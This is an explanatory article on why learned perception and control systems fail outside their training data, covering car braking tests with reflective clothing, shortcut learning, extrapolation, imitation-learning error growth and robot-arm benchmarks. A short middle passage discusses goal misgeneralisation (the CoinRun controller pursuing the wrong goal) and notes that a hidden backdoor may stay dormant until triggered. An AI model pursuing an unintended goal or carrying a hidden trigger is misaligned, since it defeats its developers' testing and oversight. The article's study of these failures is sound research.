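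The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59 and the Subaru Forester in 2% of 53, which is a single collision. These rates describe a deliberately difficult set of conditions and not the risk on ordinary roads. The researchers ran at most three trials per condition and stopped early when a car had clearly failed or succeeded. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists the average speed reductions. With low-beam headlights, the two cars that struggled slowed by these amounts:

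| Car and street lighting | Black clothes | White clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

The poor results for black clothes on an unlit road seem to come from a shortage of evidence, since high beams raised the Honda's speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%. The results with strips are harder to explain that way. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for a mannequin in black clothes but did not slow at all when the same clothes had strips on them.

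Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may have registered the strips as a segmented form instead of a whole person, but leave open whether the hardware was inadequate or the detection algorithms too brittle. Strips that reflect headlight beams back at the car could, for instance, overexpose part of the camera image and so destroy evidence. The Subaru's record shows that a production car can get enough information from these scenes, but not that the sensors in the other two cars did. All three cars used cameras, and two also had radar. Kidd and Spivey don't describe how any of the detectors were built or trained.

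Workers' safety clothing usually has its reflective strips on bright fabric, which the IIHS test did not include. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring organisation AAA, tested fluorescent shirts and trousers with reflective material on four newer cars. By day, a 2024 Honda Accord avoided the mannequin in this outfit in all five runs. At night it avoided the mannequin in none of five runs and never issued a warning. When the mannequin wore ordinary clothes at night, the car avoided it in two of five. With so few runs, the night-time difference could be due to chance. If clothing had no effect, both successes would fall in the ordinary-clothes group about 22% of the time. The contrast between day and night is much stronger, but it fits both explanations, because headlights at night produce glare and also turn the outfit into a pattern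 of bright bands. The other three cars performed no worse at night with the high-visibility outfit, and two of them avoided more collisions.

The German motoring club ADAC found a more widespread problem in 2026 when it tested six current cars. Fakti.bg's *ADAC* reports that the testers first found a speed at which each car could avoid a mannequin without warning clothing, then changed the mannequin's clothes. Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* reports that all six cars still avoided an adult mannequin in a simple warning vest, but nearly all braked too late or not at all when it wore standard reflective workwear. All six detected a child mannequin in dark clothing, but only the Mercedes-Benz CLA coped when the child mannequin wore reflective clothing and a school bag.

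ADAC attributes the failures more to how the software classifies road users than to the sensors, and believes software updates could fix many of them. The results partly support this view. The reflective vest caused no trouble, so reflective material alone was not enough to cause the failures, and ADAC suspects that reflectors worn low on the body were the problem. *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*, published by Auto.cz, adds that the problem affected both cars with only cameras and cars that combine cameras and radar. But workwear also reflects more light than a vest, and ADAC did not establish the cause for any individual car.

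Standard safety tests could easily miss this weakness. The mannequins in IIHS's usual test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the Honda CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating for night-time performance on that test. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, also tests braking for pedestrians at night without varying their clothes, according to Auto.cz. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for those mannequins. A detector could pass by relying on features that a mannequin in dark clothes has but a road worker in reflective gear lacks.

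## Why a rule that fits the training data can be the wrong rule

A detector that passes a braking test with dark-clothed mannequins may have learned to detect people, or it may have learned to detect only dark, upright shapes. Researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This matters when the models behave differently on other data.

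Suppose engineers reduce each scene in the freight yard to two yes-or-no measurements: whether the camera detects an upright silhouette, and whether a thermal sensor detects a warm moving body. The recordings contain only the first two kinds of scene in this table.

| Scene | Upright silhouette | Warm moving body | "Upright" rule | "Warm" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking (in training) | Yes | Yes | Person | Person |
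| Crates or an empty tarp (in training) | No | No | No person | No person |
| Person crawling under a tarp | No | Yes | No person | Person |
| Cardboard cut-out of a guard | Yes | No | Person | No person |

Both rules score 100% in training, and a million more recordings of the same two kinds would not show which is better. The "upright" rule misses the person under the tarp. The "warm" rule finds that person but would also report a fox as a person, so it is also wrong.

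Two yes-or-no measurements allow four combinations, and the training data include the right answer for only two of them. A rule can give either answer for each of the other two, so four rules fit the data perfectly. Adding a third measurement that always agrees with the first two in training, such as visible legs, raises the number of such rules to 2⁶, or 64. With five such measurements it is 2³⁰, more than a billion. Exactly half of those rules give the wrong answer for any given combination missing from the training data.

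### Identical training, different networks

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much of a model's behavior real training procedures leave undetermined. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. The copies classified an average of 75.9% of ordinary test images correctly, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so an engineer would have had no reason to prefer one to another.

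On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary test score barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated images. The researchers also used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. Pairs of copies disagreed on 51% of its photographs, compared with about 25% of ordinary test images from the same categories.

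A larger network, first trained on a much bigger image collection, did far better, with 55.5% accuracy on pixelated images. But its copies still differed from one another. On images with altered contrast, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.9 points, about twenty times its value on the ordinary test.

The same thing happened when D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, a task intended for clinical use, varying only the random start of the last training stage. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but sampling error alone seems unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007).

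The copies failed in different ways, which should not happen if missing data were the only problem. Training also selected, more or less arbitrarily, among networks that its own test could not distinguish. A patrol robot that finds people under tarps may therefore lose that ability when its makers retrain it on the same recordings, and the test score would not show the loss.

### Shortcuts, and why training favours them

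A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. A 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues did much to popularise the term. As D'Amour and colleagues summarise the idea, many models can do well on new data from the same source as the training data, but only some of them solve the problem in the intended way. They add that details such as the optimisation method make some solutions easier to reach than others.

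A very simple model shows how training can prefer one rule to another. Let the model compute

score = w₁ × silhouette + w₂ × warmth

and report a person when the score is positive. Suppose the silhouette measurement is +3 when an upright outline is present and −3 when it isn't, while warmth is only +1 or −1. Both weights start at zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its measurement, so w₁ is always three times w₂. If w₂ has reached some positive value c, a walking person scores 3c × 3 + c × 1 = 10c. A person under a tarp scores 3c × (−3) + c × 1 = −8c, and the model reports nobody. It did learn that warmth matters, but the larger signal outweighs it.

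If both measurements are the same size, what training adds to the two weights cancels out for the tarp, so the answer depends only on the random starting weights. This is a simple version of what happened with the 50 ResNet copies.

Something similar seems to happen in deep networks, though they have no fixed list of measurements. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, cite earlier findings that networks learn simpler patterns first, and argue that networks also favour features that vary more strongly across the data. Once an easy rule gets nearly every training example right, little error remains to push the weights towards a harder one.

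However, this preference doesn't fully determine which rule a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 language models to score how similar two sentences are, using the same architecture and training data and changing only the random seed. The models performed almost equally well on the ordinary test, but they differed in how closely their associations of occupations with women or men matched US employment figures. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

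D'Amour and colleagues also describe cases where the shortcut is the best rule for the training data. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have drawn on information that the photograph lacked, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse. A similar problem could arise in the yard if guards in the recordings carried torches whose beams were visible when the guards were not. Retraining with a new seed might remove the "upright" rule, but engineers would have to change the data to remove a torch rule, because that rule earns a higher score.

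The best-known example of a shortcut is probably fictional. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it seemed to work perfectly. Then someone noticed that all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, and they contradict one another. In some, the tanks were photographed in sunshine, and in others the photographs differ in the angle of the shadows or the way the film was developed. None can be traced to a primary source.

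The essay traces the story to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a 1960s conference about a real system, which Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall had built to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. Their group's preliminary studies had already removed absolute brightness from the images, which would have made it difficult for the system to rely on whether the day was sunny or cloudy. The essay also corrects a newer story about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Its makers had deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice.

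The surgical ink is one real case. In another, Beery and colleagues found in 2018 that classifiers recognised animals less reliably in places that were not in their training data.

### Robots that follow the camera angle

Shortcuts also affect controllers trained on very large datasets. Xing and colleagues studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. In a simulator, they instructed three controllers trained on it to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in recordings from different laboratories.

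Each laboratory tends to film a few tasks from a few camera positions, so the look of the scene gives away much of the task and a controller can do well without using the instruction. Xing and colleagues worked out how strong this link is in a simplified case with two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints. Within each dataset, tasks and viewpoints vary independently. The normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other, is then

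I = 4 / (C + 4)

Here C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints inside the two datasets, measured in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each dataset, C is 0 and I is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and I falls to one third, because the viewpoint only narrows the task to four possibilities.

The researchers then tested a real robot arm. They took π0, a controller already trained on large robot datasets, and trained it further on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. When they swapped the positions, π0 succeeded only 20% of the time and often performed the other task, which it had seen from that position in training. Adding recordings of a third object filmed from both positions removed the shortcut and raised success to 75%. Adding artificially generated views from the other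 camera position instead raised it to 55%.

More varied training data can also make a controller perform worse. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. One controller's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. Adding recordings of tarps could cause the same problem if every blue tarp had a person under it and no green one did.

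These experiments show that shortcuts occur and that the make-up of the data affects them. They don't identify which shortcuts a controller trained on the whole collection uses, and Xing and colleagues list that as an open problem.

### What a network computes far from its data

When a problem is underspecified, the training data fit many rules that give different answers on new inputs. A trained network still computes one answer for each input, and for inputs far from the training data, that answer depends largely on how engineers built the network.

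Many networks consist of ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The resulting function is piecewise linear, made of straight pieces joined at bends. Training places the bends where they help to fit the examples. Beyond the last example, another bend would not improve the fit, so the outermost piece continues in a straight line.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with networks trained on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. That gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 171 instead of 900 at x = 30. Networks with sigmoid units, whose output has an upper and a lower limit, level off instead.

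The straight-line behaviour begins close to the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fitted straight lines to the predictions of ReLU networks just outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin, and the lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that an idealised two-layer network extrapolates correctly if the true relationship is linear and the training data extend in every direction. Shortcuts can break the second condition. If camels appear only in deserts, the training data contain no examples in the direction "camel, but no desert".

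We can't tell from a good fit whether the straight line, or any other continuation, is right. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with a polynomial that imitates it. Between −π and π the two differ by less than 0.01, so measurements with more noise than that may not distinguish them. But at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Still, *Into the danger zone* notes that networks in scientific computing often work much further from their training data than pessimistic theory implies.

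Suppose a small ReLU network steers a car using one number, the car's distance from the centre of its lane, and that distance never exceeds half a metre in the training data. If the network learned to steer back in proportion to the distance, with 2 degrees at half a metre, and extends the same line beyond its training data, it will command 12 degrees at three metres. That could be far too sharp on a fast road, and the command keeps growing with the distance.

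Networks that take whole images often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets with various kinds of distribution shift. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to drift towards one constant value, usually close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input.

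Kang and colleagues traced the drift through the network's layers. Each layer multiplies the signal it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, called a bias. Training shapes the weights to pass on the kinds of signal that familiar images produce. An unfamiliar image's signal matches the weights less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. The biases on their own give approximately the best single guess for all images.

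That constant guess depends on the loss function. For a network trained to minimise squared error, it is the average of the training answers. Most recorded driving is nearly straight, so the average steering angle is close to zero, and a car whose output drifted to that average would go straight on in a bend. Average braking is also close to zero, so a car approaching the tarp would keep going. For the patrol robot, the guess is the share of training images that contain a person. If that share is 5%, the robot stays silent.

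A different loss makes the best constant answer safer. Kang and colleagues trained an image network to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, always giving the same label earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so always declining is better. The network declined more often as the images became noisier, while an ordinary classifier never did.

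It is uncertain how far this carries over to driving, because Kang and colleagues did not test controllers and left systems that imitate recorded behaviour for later work. They also found exceptions. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A tarp's creases could likewise strengthen the answer "debris" instead of weakening it. Most of the image would also still show a familiar yard, so a shortcut seems a more likely cause of failure with the tarp than a drift to the average.

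Rocha and colleagues consider the constant guess more dangerous in some respects than the runaway line, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value. They suggest that the line is typical of networks with few inputs, no limit on output values and no normalisation layers (layers that keep signals within a standard range). Kang and colleagues saw signals shrink in image networks both with and without normalisation, so it can't be the whole explanation.

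### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A controller whose steering command extrapolates along a straight line has lost competence, because it no longer drives well by any standard. A controller can also keep all its skills but use them for something its makers did not intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained a controller to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The controller earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

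By the end of training, the controller collected the coin about 95% of the time, according to Plaut. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The controller still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies, but it tended to run past the coin to the wall. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in training, just as the "upright" and "warm" rules earn the same score in the yard.

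In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained controller got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that picked at random between running right and jumping right got it in 55.50%, so most of the coins the trained controller got probably just lay in its path. Without this comparison, a reader could mistake the controller's success rate for evidence that it was at least partly seeking the coin.

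Fairly little variety in the coin's position corrected the fault. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues placed the training coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the resulting controller could find coins anywhere in the level. To make this fix, they had to know that the coin's position was the problem.

"Goal" is a convenient description of the behaviour here. Plaut cautions that a system's true internal goal can't be observed directly and may not be a coherent idea. Distinguishing a wrong goal from a loss of skill is still useful for the car in the service road. An observer would notice that something was wrong if the tarp made the car swerve, but the car might instead hold its lane and speed while driving over the person. In that case, its driving skills are intact and only its rule for what to avoid has failed.

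Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that such competent failures are limited. Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes a network capable only by rewarding what it does on the training data, so a part of the network that never does anything on those data can't have become intelligent. A harmful failure that takes intelligence must therefore come from parts that were already active in training, but under conditions that make them behave badly.

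In the forum discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, a reader turned this into a stronger conjecture, that a system too far from its training data to pursue the intended goal will not act intelligently either. If that were true, goal misgeneralisation would be largely harmless. But the reader also objected that a situation can be new to the network as a whole while remaining familiar to its parts. For example, a gap in the ground looks the same wherever the coin is.

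One commenter rejected the conjecture outright. They accepted that capable machinery must have run in training, but argued that it may do the same thing after deployment without serving the same goal. Another commenter doubted even Christiano's original claim, because every network relies on regularities in its surroundings, and those that keep it on the right goal may break down sooner than those that support its skills.

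The CoinRun result contradicts the stronger conjecture, at least for a simple game, but it is compatible with Christiano's claim, since the controller had practised all its running and jumping in training. If that claim is right, the mechanism behind a competent failure already runs on the training data, and engineers might find it by examining the network before any failure occurs. They would not need a photograph of a person under a tarp to check whether a patrol robot's detector responds to outlines or to warmth. According to the reply that rejected the conjecture, there is very little hope of finding a hidden backdoor this way, because the backdoor's mechanism may do nothing until the trigger appears.

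## How errors grow when a controller's actions decide what it sees next

In the examples of the tarp, the moved coin and the swapped cameras, the change comes from outside the network. A controller can also get itself into unfamiliar situations. The small steering network that commands 12 degrees at three metres from the lane's centre will never let the car drift that far if it steers well. But a slightly wrong command can carry the car just beyond the positions in the network's training data. The next command is then likely to be worse and to carry the car further out.

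Engineers call this a closed loop, because the controller's actions change what it senses next. The car's next image, for example, depends on how it has just steered and braked. A patrol robot on a fixed route mostly avoids this buildup of errors. Its next image is the same whether or not it raised an alarm, so missing a person in one image doesn't make the next one less familiar.

A test score is valid only for one fixed distribution, and a controller whose actions affect what it sees next shifts that distribution as soon as it replaces the human drivers it learned from. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which leads to views that were not in any demonstration. A controller can therefore predict an expert's recorded actions very accurately and still fail at the task.

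### How a small error rate adds up

In imitation learning, a controller learns from recordings of an expert, such as a skilled driver. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded moment as a separate training example, with the sensor readings as the input and the expert's action as the right answer. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell showed that the total penalty for the resulting errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

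Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (no problem) and 1 (as bad as possible, such as being off the road). On situations from the expert's own drives, the controller chooses a different action from the expert at a rate of ε_t at step t, and these rates average ε over the whole task. The argument then has three steps:

1. Until its first wrong action, the controller has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation the expert's driving could produce. The chance that the first wrong action comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
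2. After that action, the controller may be somewhere the recordings never covered. In the worst case, step t and every later step cost 1 each, which adds up to T − t + 1 and is never more than T.
3. Multiplying chance by cost and adding over all steps gives

extra cost ≤ ε₁ × T + ε₂ × (T − 1) + … + ε_T × 1 ≤ T × (ε₁ + … + ε_T) = εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the controller's ceiling is 0.001 × 100² = 10. A classifier with the same error rate would make 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 mistakes on average over 100 separate images. Doubling T to 200 doubles the classifier's figure to 0.2 and quadruples the controller's ceiling to 40.

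The extra cost reaches 10 only if all the errors fall on the first step, so that one run in ten goes wrong at once and stays wrong for all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly across the steps, the extra cost is at most about 5. Ross and Bagnell constructed a task that reaches the upper limit, so the limit can't be lowered in general, but the extra cost is lower in many tasks. It is only 0.1 if the controller gets back on course immediately after each wrong action.

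Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, measured how forgiving the task is by a number, u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If ε is the controller's error rate on the situations it reaches by itself, the extra cost over T steps is at most uεT. In the example, this maximum is 0.2 when u = 2. When u = 100, meaning that one wrong action can ruin the whole task, it is 10 again.

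In one test of behaviour cloning, a human expert steered a kart around a racing-game track floating in space. A controller trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off. More laps didn't help, because they were nearly alike and didn't show how to get back from the edge. In a test on Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The trained controller often got stuck against one, because the recordings contained no example of what to do there.

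### DAgger, and the expert it needs

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is to collect training examples in the situations the controller itself gets into. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first controller on the recordings.
2. That controller performs the task. In some versions, the expert still chooses a share of the actions in the early rounds, to keep a poor controller from spending most of its time in situations that a better one would never reach.
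3. For every situation that came up, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
4. Engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new controller on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, they keep the controller that does best in validation.

On the kart track, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. The controller almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never after 15. In the Mario game, DAgger's controllers learned to get unstuck because they had been stuck in earlier rounds. They averaged about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

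DAgger depends on an expert who can label whatever situation the controller reaches. This was easy in the Mario game, where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. A human driver would have to look at footage of a skid they weren't controlling and give the right steering angle for each frame. DAgger also requires letting a half-trained controller act, which is acceptable in a kart game but not on a road with people on it. And it only collects what the controller encounters, so a hundred rounds on a service road without tarps would add no examples of tarps.

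The guarantee also requires that some controller of the type being trained can match the expert on the whole collection, and that u is small. An expert can label a frame taken two metres in front of a person with "brake", but the label can't help on that run if braking no longer prevents the collision.

Other methods avoid running the untrained controller. *PredActor* (2026), a study of humanoid robot control, describes one called DART, which disturbs the expert during demonstrations so that the recordings include recoveries. The study recommends considering separately who gets into a situation, who labels it and whether the example stays in the training set.

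### When length matters, and when it doesn't

The εT² ceiling is calculated from an average error rate, so it has to cover the worst way the errors could be distributed across runs. In the example, an error rate of 0.001 could mean that 1 run in 1,000 is wrong at every step, which adds at most 0.1 to the average loss per run. It could also mean that 1 run in 10 contains a single wrong action, which can add up to 10. The maximum average loss depends on the share of runs in which the controller ever departs from the expert.

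Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed that share directly. They considered training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a controller heavily for giving a low probability to an action the expert took. Added up over a run, this loss measures how well the controller predicts the entire sequence of actions. Choosing the best of N candidate controllers this way, using n demonstrations, guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

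lost reward ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million candidates and δ = 5%, about 14,000 demonstrations are enough to guarantee a loss of at most 1% of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R itself equals T, so the loss grows in proportion to T and not to its square.

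The result requires that the expert always take the same action in the same situation, that one of the candidates reproduce the expert exactly, and that the controller use the same network at every step, as nearly all do in practice. If the expert's choices are partly random and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T². In experiments with a simulated walking robot, the controller's shortfall was about the same for short and long tasks, and in an Atari game it was slightly smaller for long ones. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the same conditions, DAgger and similar methods can't do better in general, though they accept that querying the expert may help in practice for reasons the theory doesn't capture.

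Counting departures from the expert works for actions such as pressing a button, where the controller either matches the expert or doesn't. It doesn't work for steering, because turning the wheel by 2.01 degrees when the expert turns it by 2 counts as an error, and almost every run contains one like it. For steering, it matters more whether a small deviation shrinks or grows. A deviation of one millimetre disappears if each step multiplies it by 0.9, but becomes nearly 14 metres after 100 steps if each step multiplies it by 1.1.

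Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such exponential growth can occur even in systems where disturbances die out both by themselves and when the expert is in control. In their examples, any imitator that is smooth (similar inputs give similar actions) and deterministic (chance plays no part) makes exponentially larger errors in use than on the expert's recordings.

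The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The learner can't tell from the recordings which system it faces, so an imitator that follows them closely must destabilise one of the two. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, random actions and no action both ended with smaller errors than any learned controller.

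This theorem shows that bad cases exist, not that they are common. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions, and its errors didn't grow with the length of the task. In the simulation, a controller that planned eight actions and carried them all out before looking again did much better than ordinary behaviour cloning. This technique, called action chunking, is now common in robotics. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback. Many robot arms roughly meet that condition, because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards the commanded position.

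If a car's steering is held still, a small error in heading takes it steadily further from its lane. For systems that may be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no method using only ordinary expert recordings can rule out exponential growth in errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues showed that adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations can be enough to prevent this growth, because the expert then has to correct small deviations in the directions where errors would otherwise grow. This takes only one round of recording, and on a simulated humanoid it was more reliable than DAgger, whose early controllers performed too poorly to produce useful examples.

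All these results assume that the controller will operate in the surroundings where the expert gave the demonstrations. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) drops that assumption, but in exchange its controller may decline to act.

### Copying a side effect of the expert's action

Behaviour cloning can also fail because it learns which observations accompany the expert's actions, not which ones cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car that has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking so well in the recordings that a network can learn to brake when the light is on and score well on held-out recordings. When that network drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it never starts braking. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to rely on the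 view of the road and drives better.

This can happen even without a dashboard light. Suppose a recording has ten frames per second, and the driver presses or releases the brake twice a minute. The rule "do whatever you did in the last frame" is right in 598 of 600 frames, or 99.7%. A controller that follows this rule and starts with the brake released will never brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. It arises when a controller can work out the previous action from the recent history in its input.

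de Haan and colleagues point to results from an earlier driving study set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Its two networks had the same design, but only one received the car's recent positions:

| | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

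The network with more information predicted the recorded driving better but drove worse. The collision counts varied a lot, with a spread of 5.72 around the first figure, so that row alone would be weak evidence. But de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in simpler games. When they printed the previous action as a small number in the corner of the Pong screen, the network's error on held-out recordings fell, but it also scored lower when it played the game.

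A network that relies on the brake light has learned an unusual shortcut. A change of driver is enough to make it fail, even if the road, weather and traffic stay the same, whereas the "upright" rule fails only when something in the yard changes.

The remedy is to intervene to find out which inputs matter. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs. They then either let it act with different subsets and compared the rewards, or asked an expert about the situations where its actions differed most between subsets. The second method needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger, because the answers were used only to choose between a limited number of explanations.

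Recent robot controllers have similar faults. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a task in which a robot packs a fast-food order. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the human operator always packed one first. When the researchers varied the task, controllers lost track of which steps they had completed, apparently because they judged their progress from how the table looked.

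### Robot arms that take images and instructions

Many current robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks from 2023 on which many controllers now succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes two later, harder versions of the test. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects, their starting positions, the instructions or the surroundings, and LIBERO-Plus applies fixed changes of increasing difficulty.

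*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LIBERO-PRO to test what happens when the requested object swaps places with another. Five of six controllers closed their gripper almost exclusively where the object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. Its internal computations for the object's name drew on the part of the image where the object now was, but it usually didn't act on that information.

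The instruction influences π0.5's movements both through the image and directly, and the researchers then blocked each route. By a stricter count, the intact network reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the direct route blocked and the object in its usual place, π0.5 still reached it 199 times in 200, so an ordinary test wouldn't have revealed that this route was leading the arm to the wrong place. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one, without retraining, raised success on moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

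These arms go wrong on their first reach, which points to a shortcut more than to accumulating errors. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) comes closer to testing the closed loop, because it also makes changes after the robot has started. Its 20 types of mid-task change caused the average drop of 26.5 percentage points. Its 22 types of fixed change, set before the task begins, lowered success by 25 to 42 points, or 32 on average. Six of the 17 controllers show the range:

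| Controller | Original conditions | Fixed changes | Mid-task changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |

The two lists contain different changes, so the smaller average drop for mid-task changes doesn't show that they are easier to handle. Results are mixed when the same type of change appears in both lists. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the target location for an object was different from the start, but only 29.2% when that location moved during the task. The pattern reversed for camera changes, with LingBot-VA succeeding 6.3% of the time after a fixed change and 60.8% after one partway through.

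The averages also combine types of mid-task change that had very different success rates. Five controllers studied more closely succeeded 91% to 98% of the time under the original conditions. Their success rates fell to between 5% and 50% when the target moved while the arm was approaching it, and to between 18% and 65% when they had to recover from a setback and replan. Most of them were therefore much better at repeating a demonstrated movement than at getting back to one after a disruption.

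One experiment tested whether the controllers used what they saw after a change. The researchers repeated the last image from before the change for the rest of the task, so the controller was in effect working from memory. With no change in the scene, this cost π0.5 only about eight points in a typical comparison, so much of its ordinary success doesn't depend on watching what happens. The results were stranger when an obstacle appeared in the arm's path:

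| Controller | Live images | Frozen images |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 9.0% | 50.0% |
| π0.5 | 21.1% | 41.3% |
| FastWAM | 18.3% | 36.3% |
| Anchor-Align | 13.9% | 25.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 16.8% | 13.8% |

Four of the five controllers did better when they couldn't see the obstacle. Seeing it probably disrupted their movements without leading them to go around it. Success still meant completing the original task, so some of the blind runs may have brushed past the obstacle and still counted as successes.

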